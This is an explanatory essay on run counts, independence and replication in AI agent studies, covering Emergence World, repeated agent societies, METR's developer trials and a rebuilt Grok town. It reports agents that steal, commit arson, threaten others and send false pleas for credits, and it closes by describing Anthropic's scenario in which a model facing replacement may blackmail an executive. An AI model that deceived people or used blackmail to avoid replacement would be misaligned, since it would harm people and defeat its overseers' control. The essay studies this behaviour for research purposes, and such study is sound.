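Emergence AI does not always follow its own disclaimer. When Akkil and colleagues define the crime measure, they write that a high count under identical rules would show that the tendency comes from the model. Based on the Gemini world, the blog post suggests that highly creative agents may be "structurally predisposed" to instability. Both are general claims about models, and one published run of each world is too little evidence for them.

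### What happened and how often it happens

A single run can show that something is possible. Kade, a character whose role was to take risks, ran on Claude in both the Claude world and the mixed world. In the Claude world, it broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These thefts disprove the claim that Claude agents never steal in this environment, regardless of what happens in later runs.

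One run can also show the order in which events happened. In the Grok world, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor at 18:25 on the first day, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, the Grok version of Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. The logs establish this order, but they are weaker evidence about causes. In the mixed world, Kade's thefts followed the fires, and Kade complained about the fires in its message to Flora, but it might have stolen anyway. Researchers could test this by restoring that world to a point before the fires and running it several times with arson disabled and several times with it allowed.

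A single run cannot show how often something happens across runs. Kade's thefts could occur in nearly every run of the mixed world or in one run out of a hundred. Deciding which model is safer requires comparing such frequencies. The difference between the Claude and Gemini worlds reflects both the model and chance, and separating the two requires repeat runs.

Emergence AI has those repeat runs, but Akkil and colleagues do not report how many there were or their results. They write only that the runs agreed in general character, and agreement is easy to find when the categories are broad. Their definitions also do not match the published labels. They define a world as collapsed if fewer than half of its agents are still operating before the 15 days are over. The GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds meet that definition, as does the Grok world, but the paper labels the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction"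 and the mixed world "complexity". The definition of dysfunction also requires an intact population, but every agent in the GPT-5-mini world died.

Small design choices can also matter more than luck. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They gave GPT-5.2 agents the same strategic personality in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table. Cooperation rates differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. In another model, the same change made a difference of 1 point. Each condition had 30 runs, so luck is very unlikely to explain the larger gap. If Emergence World is as sensitive, rewriting the ten characters' descriptions could change which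 world collapses.

Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger checks. They require the least for exploratory work, more for claims about why a society behaves as it does, and the most for policy advice. They think even exploratory work should show that a result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. That standard is sensible for claims about agents in general, but it is stricter than necessary for a claim that something can happen, because Kade's thefts happened however much the prompt contributed to them.

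Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* also raised the question, in its headline, of whether agents would do the same in the real world. More runs of the simulation cannot answer that, because every run takes place in the same artificial town, where an agent can commit arson with a single tool call.

### Why 683 crimes are not 683 observations

If crimes occurred independently at a steady rate, the standard error of a count of 683 would be its square root, about 26, and the 95% interval for the expected number of crimes would be roughly 632 to 734. That interval would seem narrow enough to rank the Gemini world above the mixed world with confidence.

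But one crime often leads to another, as when Anchor punched Blackbox back. If the 683 crimes came in feuds of ten, there would be only about 68 independent events. The standard error would then be 10 × √68, or about 83, and the interval would widen to roughly 520 to 845. Even this wider interval assumes that feuds break out at the same rate in every run. In another run, the agents might pass an effective law in the first week and commit only 50 crimes. The published run contains no information about how likely that is.

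In the mixed world, the Gemini agents Flora and Mira committed 114 and 102 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues counted, or 91% between them. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed 3. Akkil and colleagues conclude that crime rates depend on the model and not the role, but these three agents had the same model and very different records. If Flora and Mira had been as peaceful as Anchor, the total would have been 27.

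Deception counts have the same problem. A language model that searched the logs flagged 29 deceptive actions in the Claude world, but Akkil and colleagues estimate that these came from about six episodes. An agent that sends the same false plea to five others adds five to the count.

The ten agents in a world are not ten independent observations either. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) created populations of eight agents from one Qwen3 model and asked them to divide a budget. Half the agents in each population received one private briefing and half received another. In some populations, the agents then talked for 30 rounds with others who had the same briefing, while in the rest they did not talk.

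All the agents took a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after. It scores five traits from 1 to 5. Summed over the five traits, answers changed by about 0.92 points more in the populations that talked than in the silent ones. In the first of two budget scenarios, all eight talking populations changed more than any of the five silent ones. There are 1,287 ways to choose 8 populations out of 13, and only one gives a result this extreme, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

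Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population counts as one observation, but their data support this less firmly than the title suggests. In a further condition, agents wrote down their thoughts alone, using the same number of model calls. These agents' answers changed by about 0.7 points more than those of the silent agents. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the change may therefore come from producing a long text, with or without a partner.

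A change in the average answer is also not the same as a loss of independence. Agents are dependent if those in one population resemble each other more than they resemble agents in other populations. The ICC can measure this, as the share of the variation that lies between populations. For populations of m agents, the number of independent agents that would carry the same information is:

- effective number = number of agents / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

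The divisor is called the design effect. In the second scenario, the ICC for the talking populations was 0.034, so the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.034 = 1.24, and the 64 agents provide about as much information as 52 independent ones. In the first scenario, the estimated ICC was slightly below zero, which implies no loss. The largest design effect, 1.9, came from agents that never interacted. With only five to eight populations in each condition, these estimates are probably mostly noise.

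The stronger reason to count each world once is that agents in Emergence World share the same conditions. A fire closes a building to everyone, and a new law binds every agent. In each of the four single-model worlds, either all ten agents survived or all ten died. If agents in the same world always share the same fate, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for survival is 1, the design effect is 10, and ten agents provide as much information as one independent agent. With an ICC of 0.5, they would provide as much as 1.8 independent agents. The true ICC is unknown because estimating it requires several worlds with the same model.

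The five worlds share one cast of characters and one set of prompts, so they are not fully separate experiments. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge among agents, has a similar design. It uses three random seeds, each of which fixes the agents' starting opinions and order for every model tested. It therefore treats agreement among its results as evidence that they are consistent within the design, not that they generalise.

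### What three or five runs would add

Repeat runs of a whole world do provide separate observations, and a few of them can be informative. Suppose that every run of the Grok world ends with all the agents dead. If the probability of this outcome is p, then n independent runs will all show it with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which pⁿ equals 0.05:

- lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

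If p were any lower, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing the outcome in every run.

Now suppose that a second model gives the opposite outcome in every run, so that all n Grok worlds die out and all n Claude worlds survive. If the model made no difference, every way of dividing the 2n results into two groups of n would be equally likely. Only one division puts all the dead worlds under Grok, so the one-sided exact p-value is:

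- p-value = 1 / C(2n, n)

With three runs each, there are 20 possible divisions, and the p-value is 1/20. With five runs each, there are 252.

| Runs of each model | Lower bound on the outcome's probability | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

A single run in which the Grok world died out is compatible with Grok worlds dying out only one time in 20. Likewise, a single Claude world without crime is compatible with crime in up to 95% of Claude worlds. These bounds use only the runs themselves, so someone with other evidence about the models could reasonably settle on a narrower range.

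Emergence AI's repeat runs improve on this if the company's description of them is right. If "several" means three to five, and the agents died out in every Grok run, the lower bound on the probability of that outcome is 0.37 for three runs and 0.55 for five. That would rule out a rare accident but would not show that a Grok world nearly always dies out. Raising the lower bound to 0.9 would take 29 runs with the same result.

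The one-sided p-value is appropriate only if the researchers predicted in advance which model would do worse. Otherwise they need the two-sided value, which, as Zheng and colleagues point out, cannot fall below 0.10 with three runs of each model.

Ranking the four single-model worlds by crime would take at least five runs of each model, 20 in total, with no overlap between any two models' crime totals. The same p-values apply to crime totals if every run of one model has more crimes than every run of the other. Four models make six pairs, and a common correction for testing six pairs divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, to 0.0083. Five runs of each model give a two-sided p-value of 0.0079, just under the corrected threshold.

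### The case for a single long run

Repeating a long simulation takes a lot of computation. The five published runs of Emergence World contain 70,489 actions, and for each action a model has to read a long prompt with the agent's memories, relationships and surroundings. Researchers have less reason to run a short simulation only once. Zheng and colleagues' 56 main runs took about 90 hours of processor time on H200 chips, or about 1.6 hours per run.

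Researchers with a fixed budget can do several short runs instead of one long one. Three five-day runs would cost roughly as much as one 15-day run, and they would be long enough to test whether the Grok world usually dies out within four days. Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds' crime totals diverged within the first week. But five-day runs would have missed Kade's thefts on day 10, and a study of slow change needs long runs.

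In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of three agents talk for 200 rounds, with three runs for each model. The analysis measures how the conversation changes within each run, then compares the runs in pairs. A single run of any length would allow only the first measurement.

Long runs can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Emergence AI's blog post describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own deletion. The Claude agents' false pleas for credits are a more useful example because the environment records every balance. One occurrence of this behaviour is enough to justify running many short simulations in which agents have credits to spare and counting how often they ask for more.

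Detailed logs make a single run more useful because they let researchers check what happened. The model that searched for deception flagged 28 actions in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues compared each one with the records of payments, votes and actions. They confirmed 12, rejected 7 and could not settle the other 9. In this world and others, some of the rejected flags were for true complaints about thefts and fires.

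The records also show whether agents did what they talked about. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote. Across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals, and in one of those the recipient returned the payment. Someone who read only the conversations would conclude that vote-buying was common.

Emergence AI released the prompts, the configuration and the logs of the representative runs, so other people can count the crimes again or rebuild the world. The release does not cover the other runs. A short table with the number of survivors and crimes in each of those runs would let readers calculate these bounds.

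## When authors repeat their own study

Emergence AI ran each of its simulated towns several times but published the numbers from only one run of each. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one simulated society ten times, without deliberately changing anything between runs, and compared all ten in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated its trial of AI coding tools after they had improved. Its estimate went from a slowdown to a possible speedup, and METR warned readers not to rely on the new number.

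### Ten runs of one society

In Alisch and colleagues' simulation, fifty agents share a public feed, private messages and group workspaces, but have no task. Each agent has a persona (a fixed description of a character) and a memory that it writes itself. An agent wakes when it receives a notification or after 30 minutes without activity, then decides whether to read, post, message someone or stop. Each run lasted about 70 hours.

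Before the first run, Alisch and colleagues fixed the exact versions of the model (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) and its serving software. They avoided commercial services for these runs because an unannounced model update could have caused differences between them. They did not fix the random seeds. The ten runs therefore differ only in which tokens the model sampled and in the resulting timing of the agents' turns.

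In all ten runs, the agents contacted many others at first and then kept in touch with only a few. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the probability that a run shows this pattern is therefore 0.74.

Alisch and colleagues also compared 37 numerical measures across the runs and found 32 of them stable. They count a measure as stable if its standard deviation across runs is less than 0.71 times its mean. This rule is lenient, since a count that averages 100 could have a standard deviation of 70 and still pass. Most measures were well below this limit, with a median ratio of 0.17 among the 31 that the paper plots. For example, agents returned 82% of direct-message links on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

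The five measures that failed describe whether agents prefer partners who resemble them, for instance by coming from the same region. Their averages were close to zero, and such a measure will fail this rule even if it hardly varies. The failures therefore mean that the agents had no consistent preference for similar partners, not that the ten societies differed greatly.

### Which pairs formed again

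An average can stay stable even if which agents talk to each other changes completely. To test this, Alisch and colleagues looked for "sustained dyads", pairs of agents that stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row. In an average run, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs among fifty agents (6.6%) became sustained.

If every pair had the same 6.6% chance in every run, the binomial distribution gives the number that should recur:

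- expected pairs in at least m of 10 runs = 1,225 × P(Binomial(10, 0.066) ≥ m)

For four or more runs, this comes to 3.5 pairs. Alisch and colleagues found 23. But some agents are more sociable than others, and two very sociable agents will often end up together even if neither has any special interest in the other.

To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the partners within each run by repeatedly taking two sustained pairs, such as A–B and C–D, and swapping partners to make A–D and C–B. This changed who each agent's partners were but not how many it had. Across 400 reshufflings of all ten runs, an average of 12.2 pairs recurred in four or more runs, and chance alone would produce 23 such pairs less than once in 400 tries.

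| Runs in which a pair was sustained | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected from sociability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Only a few particular pairs tend to re-form. Of the 544 pairs that were sustained at least once, 370 were sustained in only one run. The published counts imply that any two runs shared, on average, 8.8 of about 81 sustained pairs, compared with the 7.6 expected from sociability alone. That difference is too small to tell from chance, so someone who compared just two runs would have seen no clear sign of special pairings. The excess is clear only among the few pairs that recurred four times or more.

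Five runs would probably have missed the excess too. When Alisch and colleagues drew random sets of five from their ten runs, the excess was not significant in the typical set. The result also depends somewhat on the seven-hour cutoff, which they chose using the same ten runs. The excess remains at cutoffs from five to ten hours but disappears at four.

### The same society with another model

Alisch and colleagues then ran the society ten times with the same personas and a different model, Llama 4 Scout. No pair recurred in four or more runs, although sociability alone predicted 1.9 such pairs. An excess as large as in the original runs would have produced about 3.7, with about a 2% chance of seeing none. The special pairings are therefore repeatable with one model and one set of personas, but they may not exist elsewhere. Five runs with each of three other sets of personas showed no excess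 either, but five are too few to rule one out.

A promising first run with Llama 4 Scout also failed to hold up when repeated. With the original model, pairs whose first exchange expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.29 times as likely as the average pair to go on to sustained contact. The first Llama 4 Scout run gave a ratio of 1.39, but the average over all ten runs was 1.04, which implies that the nine later runs averaged 1.00. If the researchers had stopped after one run, they would have reported that the effect carries over to a second model.

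They did not repeat every part of the study in this way. In one experiment, they restarted a saved society after swapping two agents' memories and conversation histories, and each agent began to behave more like the one whose memories it had received. The saved state provides a good control because the same society also continued without the swap, but each version ran only once, for 24 hours.

The ten runs also share any flaws in the setup. For example, the definition of contact includes reading another agent's public posts, so in every run a "sustained" pair may consist largely of one agent reading another. All five authors work at Prior Computers, and the platform that runs the societies is proprietary, so an outside team would have to build its own platform before it could repeat the work.

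### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

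Across 246 tasks, allowing developers to use AI made their work take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

The raw averages differ by 34% rather than 19%. By chance, the tasks where developers could use AI were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts made before the coin flip. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that predicts the logarithm of the time taken from the forecast and whether AI was allowed. Logarithms suit this because AI is more likely to change a task's time by a percentage than by a fixed number of minutes.

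Because the result was unexpected, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the low reliability of the AI's code. They found evidence against six, and the other ten remained unclear. One of the ten was that developers who rely heavily on AI might be less willing to join a trial that sometimes forbids it. This reluctance became the main problem when METR repeated the trial.

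### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began the second round in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole coding task on their own, were widely used by then. METR kept the coin flip for each task but cut the pay to $50 an hour. Allowing AI changed the time taken by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

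METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because some developers stayed out of the study and others withheld tasks before random assignment. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

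For example, suppose AI halves the time on half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average change in the logarithm of the time is 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.35, which is a saving of 29%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, such tasks make up only a third of those submitted, and a perfectly conducted trial will measure a saving of 21%. If the developer holds back all of them, the trial will measure no saving.

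In this example, the trial correctly measures the effect of AI on the tasks it includes, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work. Dropping a task after the coin flip causes a different problem, because it makes the two groups of tasks differ. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. If they abandoned the slowest ones, work without AI would look quicker than it really was.

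The time records had also become less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The trial would understate the benefit of AI if they counted the waiting time, and overstate the benefit if they forgot time spent checking on the agent. Some also said that the finished work differed with AI, for example in the amount of tests or documentation.

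METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. This is the most likely reading, because the selection of developers and tasks biases the estimates downward, but it is not certain, given the problems with timing. Based on interviews and surveys, METR also thinks the selection occurred mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI. But pay fell by two-thirds at the same time, and the trial cannot separate the two causes.

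### An outside look at the follow-up data

METR released the data from both rounds, so other people could examine the selection problem. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speedup of 6% across the whole second sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the others. That fits METR's account, because developers said they held back tasks with large expected savings.

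TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, the speedup would be about 20%. This figure shows how sensitive the result is to missing data, but it is not a corrected estimate. TFD deliberately made choices that favour large speedups, including the one-hour threshold, and gave no margins of error. Any estimate of the effect on tasks that nobody submitted requires assumptions about those tasks.

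### Comparing the two rounds

Both estimates are uncertain, so the change from +19% to −18% may not be a real reversal. Percentage changes in time are easiest to compare as logarithms. An increase of 19% multiplies the time by 1.19, and ln 1.19 is 0.174. A 95% interval on this scale is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error for the first trial is (ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) / 3.92 = 0.079.

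| Developers | Change in time | Logarithm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | 0.174 | 0.079 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −0.198 | 0.144 |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −0.041 | 0.063 |

The first estimate and the returning developers' estimate differ by 0.372. If the two are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.079² + 0.144²) = 0.164, so they are about 2.3 standard errors apart. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. The new developers' estimate differs from the first by 2.1 standard errors.

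The estimates are probably not independent, since the same ten people contributed to both. If the developers whom AI helped most in the first round were also helped most in the second, errors in the two estimates would partly cancel in the gap between them. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors. It would be better to compare only the ten returning developers across both rounds, which the released data make possible.

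The data give fairly good evidence that the measured effect changed, but little evidence of how much. Assuming the estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5% to a 50% reduction in the ratio of time with AI to time without it. The second round alone does not establish a speedup, because both of its intervals include zero.

In the terms used for published results, the second round's −18% is an update rather than a correction. It doesn't show that the first trial was wrong, because the first trial tested early-2025 tools on one set of tasks and the second round tested later tools on another. Becker and colleagues had written in 2025 that future models might speed up developers in exactly the same setting. A mistake in the first trial could also produce a gap between the two results, but the second round gives no particular reason to suspect one.

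Quoting the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI tools today is a different mistake, because it was measured with tools that most developers have since replaced. The 18% speedup is no better as a measure of today's tools, because it comes from ten people who agreed to return at a third of their earlier pay, using tools from late 2025 on tasks they were willing to do without AI.

### What METR did next

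METR listed several ways to avoid the selection problem. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that developers would accept the restriction. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding any back but would make the work less realistic. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the problem of developers holding back tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

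METR also turned to evidence that does not require anyone to give up AI. It describes how Amy Deng, one of its researchers, used 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the time saved. Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question (METR, 2026).

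A threefold increase in speed means 67% less time, far more than either group saved in the second trial. Some of the gap may be real, because the survey came later and did not exclude the tasks that developers refuse to do by hand. People may also use AI for extra tasks that it makes quick but that are not worth much. In a separate analysis, METR distinguishes between the speedup on tasks people would have done anyway, the speedup on the tasks they now choose, and the gain in value.

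But people can misjudge their own speed, as the first trial showed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and they may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects their answers are closer to the truth, although the staff may have overcorrected. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

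The survey avoids the selection of tasks but relies on self-reports, which the first trial showed to be unreliable. If the trial and the survey had agreed, their agreement would have been stronger evidence than a third trial with the same design, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

### What authors can and cannot check

Authors who repeat their own study can check which results were due to chance. By running their society ten times, Alisch and colleagues separated its repeatable features from the accidents of one run and found that their first result with Llama 4 Scout was misleading. Authors also know how they did the original work, so they are less likely than an outside team to misread the procedure.

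Authors who repeat their own study tend to repeat its mistakes, and extra runs then shrink the margin of error without correcting the result. In a well-known example, the psychologist Daryl Bem published a paper in 2011 that reported nine experiments on whether people can sense future events. Laws (2013) argues in *Negativland* that such work needs independent replication, however many times one author repeats it.

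Authors also have a reason to want the same answer twice. Even an honest researcher may stop looking for errors after getting the expected result, but may check the code after a surprising one, find a real flaw and run the study again. If researchers recheck only disappointing results, the published ones will lean towards the original finding. A repetition that goes against its authors' earlier claim is therefore more convincing. METR published numbers that undercut its best-known result, and Alisch and colleagues reported that their main finding about pairs did not appear with a second model.

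Readers also cannot see replication attempts that authors never publish. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* reports a survey in which 874 researchers said they had tried to replicate their own published work. Of these, 373 (43%) had failed at least once, and only 313 (36%) had published their most recent attempt.

Studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Laws describes a survey of researchers who study psychological therapies, in which 66% of studies with a positive outcome were published, compared with 22% of the others. Suppose that half of authors' replications of their own studies succeed, and that the same publication rates apply. Out of 100 attempts, 33 successes and 11 failures would be published, so readers would see a success rate of 75% when the true rate was 50%.

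Unreported attempts are an even greater risk with simulations and benchmarks, because another run may take only a few hours and leave no trace outside the laboratory. Ten reported runs are strong evidence, but much less so if the researchers chose them as the best of thirty. Researchers can remove this doubt by stating the number of runs before they start and publishing a result for each one, including those that crashed.

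### Replications with and without the original authors

Psychology has enough replications to compare those by the original authors with those by others. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the full history of 100 leading psychology journals for articles that used the word "replication" and read a random sample of 500. Most of the replications they found agreed with the original study, but agreement was significantly less likely when the two articles shared no author.

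Makel and Plucker later found the same pattern in education research (*Facts Are More Important Than Novelty*, 2014). According to a summary in *Replication – The ugly duckling of science?*, almost two-thirds of the education replications succeeded, but only about half of those that shared no author with the original study did. About half of the replications involved the original authors, which implies that roughly 80% of that group succeeded.

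These surveys probably missed most replications. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* (2026) re-examined the 2012 work and found that database searches for the word miss more than 80% of the articles whose authors describe a replication, because the database entries contain too little of each article's text. The difference between the two groups may still be real, but authors who mention a replication prominently may be more likely to have a clear success to report.

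The difference has several possible explanations, with different implications for studies of AI agents. One is that the original authors are better at carrying out the experiment. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, tested a version of this idea on 100 attempts to replicate five psychology studies. They found that a researcher's standing, measured by the h-index, which combines how many papers a person has published with how often those papers are cited, did not predict who succeeded. But a well-cited researcher may know nothing about a particular experiment, so this result is stronger evidence against general expertise as the explanation than against familiarity with the procedure.

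A related explanation is that an effect depends on unnoticed circumstances that the original laboratory reproduces without trying. If so, an effect that survives several variations within one paper should be easier for outsiders to replicate. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* (Kunert, 2016) checked this with data from a large project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Independent replications succeeded for 12 of the 42 effects (29%) that the original authors had already replicated in the same paper, and for 22 of the 54 effects (41%) that they had shown only once.

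Kunert concludes that questionable research practices are the better explanation. Authors who stop collecting data as soon as a result is significant, or who leave out failed experiments, can produce a false result several times. The data are evidence against the idea that repetition within a paper makes a finding more reliable, but the gap of 12 percentage points is only about 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to show that repetition makes a finding less reliable. The comparison is also uneven because 69% of the effects with internal replications came from social psychology, where findings are harder to replicate, compared with 46% of the effects without them.

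The difference could also come from which replications are run and published. Authors may publish their successful replications and leave the failures unpublished, as the survey of therapy researchers suggests. Outsiders may choose to replicate findings they already doubt. Either habit would produce a gap even if authors and outsiders were equally careful and equally likely to succeed with any given study.

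Psychology's percentages don't apply to AI agents, but some of these explanations fit agents better than others. Skill at running the experiment matters less when the authors release a program that carries out every step. Hidden circumstances still matter, because authors who rerun their own setup keep details such as its memory limit the same. Unpublished attempts may be the largest problem, because agents are so cheap to rerun.

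## When other people rebuild the experiment

When an outside team rebuilds an experiment and gets a different result, the original finding may be wrong, or the new setup may lack something the finding depends on.

### What a rebuild tests

Suppose agents in one team's simulated market fix prices, and a second team rebuilds the market and sees no price-fixing. The second team expected to see it because they assumed that the original finding was true and that the new market matched the old one in every way that matters. The failed replication means that one of these assumptions is wrong or that one of the teams had an unusual set of runs, and it takes more evidence to tell which.

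| Possible cause | Example | Way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | One team had an unusual set of runs | Do more runs of both versions |
| A changed model | The company has retired the original model | Run old and new models in the same setup while both exist |
| A changed environment | The tools, prompts or time limits differ | Restore the original details one at a time |
| An error in the original | The scoring counted failed attempts as successes | Rescore the original logs |
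| An error in the rebuild | The new code drops part of a prompt | Test the new code on a case with a known result |

Chance alone can cause many replications to fail, because a true effect right at the threshold of significance will reach significance only about half the time.

How much a failure should lower confidence depends on how well the rebuild matches the original. Suppose a reader is 70% sure of a finding. If it is true, a closely matched rebuild will confirm it 90% of the time, but one that has lost an important detail will confirm it only 20% of the time. If it is false, either kind will appear to confirm it 5% of the time. For a rebuild that is 90% likely to be a close match, Bayes' rule gives:

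- chance of failure if the finding is true = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17
- confidence after a failure = (0.7 × 0.17) / (0.7 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.29

If the rebuild is only 50% likely to be a close match, confidence falls to 0.53 instead.

A successful rebuild is strong evidence, but it counts for much less if the second team adjusted its setup until the expected result appeared.

### A second Grok town

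Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt Emergence World, the simulated town where all ten Grok agents had died within about four days. They mainly wanted to test ways of controlling crime among agents, and found that blocking harmful actions worked better than punishing them.

On 30 October 2026 they asked Emergence AI for the simulation's code. They wrote their own version from the published prompts, character profiles, town constitution and logs, and had received no reply by the time they finished. The logs filled some gaps. For example, the original paper mentions 20 types of relationship but names only four, and the logs contained 14.

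| | Original Grok world | Rebuilt town |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.20, because the original had been retired |
| Tools | About 120 | 39 |
| Locations | More than 40 | 25 |
| Planned length | 15 days | 2 or 3 days, with time-based rules five times faster |
| Ways to get credits | Votes, gifts and theft | Also paid work |
| Actions counted as crimes | Punches, thefts and arson | Also intimidation |

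Hyland-Wood and colleagues did 79 main runs and 16 pilot runs, all with Grok agents. In the first two pilots, every agent died from lack of energy. The team wanted crime rather than starvation to decide the outcome, so they added paid work. Before their second study, they also increased the rewards for crime, choosing the smallest increase that produced at least ten crimes a day in a town without enforcement. They did this tuning before the main runs and published every pilot.

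Because of the tuning, the rebuilt town's resemblance to the original is weak evidence that the original result was right. The paper's introduction presents the baseline runs as reproducing Emergence AI's results, but a later section calls the town "a re-implementation, not a replication", which is more accurate.

The first study included three baseline runs, in which nothing prevented or punished crime. They averaged 12.3 crimes (range 0 to 33) and 4.0 survivors (range 2 to 7). Two of the three towns collapsed, meaning that fewer than five agents survived in each. The published figures imply that the town with the most crimes, 33, also had the most survivors, seven, while the two that collapsed had four crimes between them.

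In the rebuilt experiment, agents died because they ran out of energy, sometimes while holding credits they could have spent on recharging. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the original experiment's logs and concluded that the deaths there also appeared to come from lack of energy. This undercuts the common reading, repeated in their own introduction, that the original Grok society destroyed itself through violence.

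In the second study, five three-day baseline runs produced 191 crimes in total, or about 13 a day. The original Grok world had about 46 a day. The two rates are not comparable, because the rebuilt town compresses time, rewards crime differently and counts intimidation, which made up most of its crimes.

The rebuild is more informative about how much such worlds vary. In one version of the town, five runs under identical rules had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. The mean and standard deviation are both 52. If crimes occurred independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would be about √52, or 7. One violent run is therefore weak evidence about the average. If the original Grok world, which had 183 crimes, varied as much in proportion, another run could easily have had 20 or 400.

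One character, Anchor, committed 152 of the 191 baseline crimes (80%), and 90% of the crimes across all versions in the second study. Its profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". All ten agents in the rebuilt town used the same model, so the model cannot explain why Anchor committed so many more crimes than the others. Emergence AI's researchers, however, had concluded that crime depends on the model and not the role. In the original mixed world, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only 3 of 237 crimes. Grok may follow the instruction to create conflict more readily than Gemini does, although the two towns also differ in many other ways.

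Because of these differences, the rebuilt experiment can't directly confirm or refute the original Grok result. A better test of the original comparison would be to run Claude and Grok agents in the same rebuilt town, so that any flaw in the new code would affect both. If the Claude town were still more peaceful, the difference between models would have been reproduced in different software. Hyland-Wood and colleagues list tests with other models as future work.

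### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the second case, the code is public, so outsiders can use the exact prompts, but the models have changed. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for models that, without being asked, choose harmful actions to pursue a goal or avoid replacement.

The model plays Alex, an agent that handles email for a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and will have Alex replaced that afternoon. In the main version, Alex also has instructions to serve American interests, which the company no longer prioritises. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the replacement. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody who could overrule Kyle was reachable.

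Anthropic collected 100 responses from each of 16 models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified all the responses with the help of simple text matching. The table shows the share of responses that contained blackmail for seven of the models.

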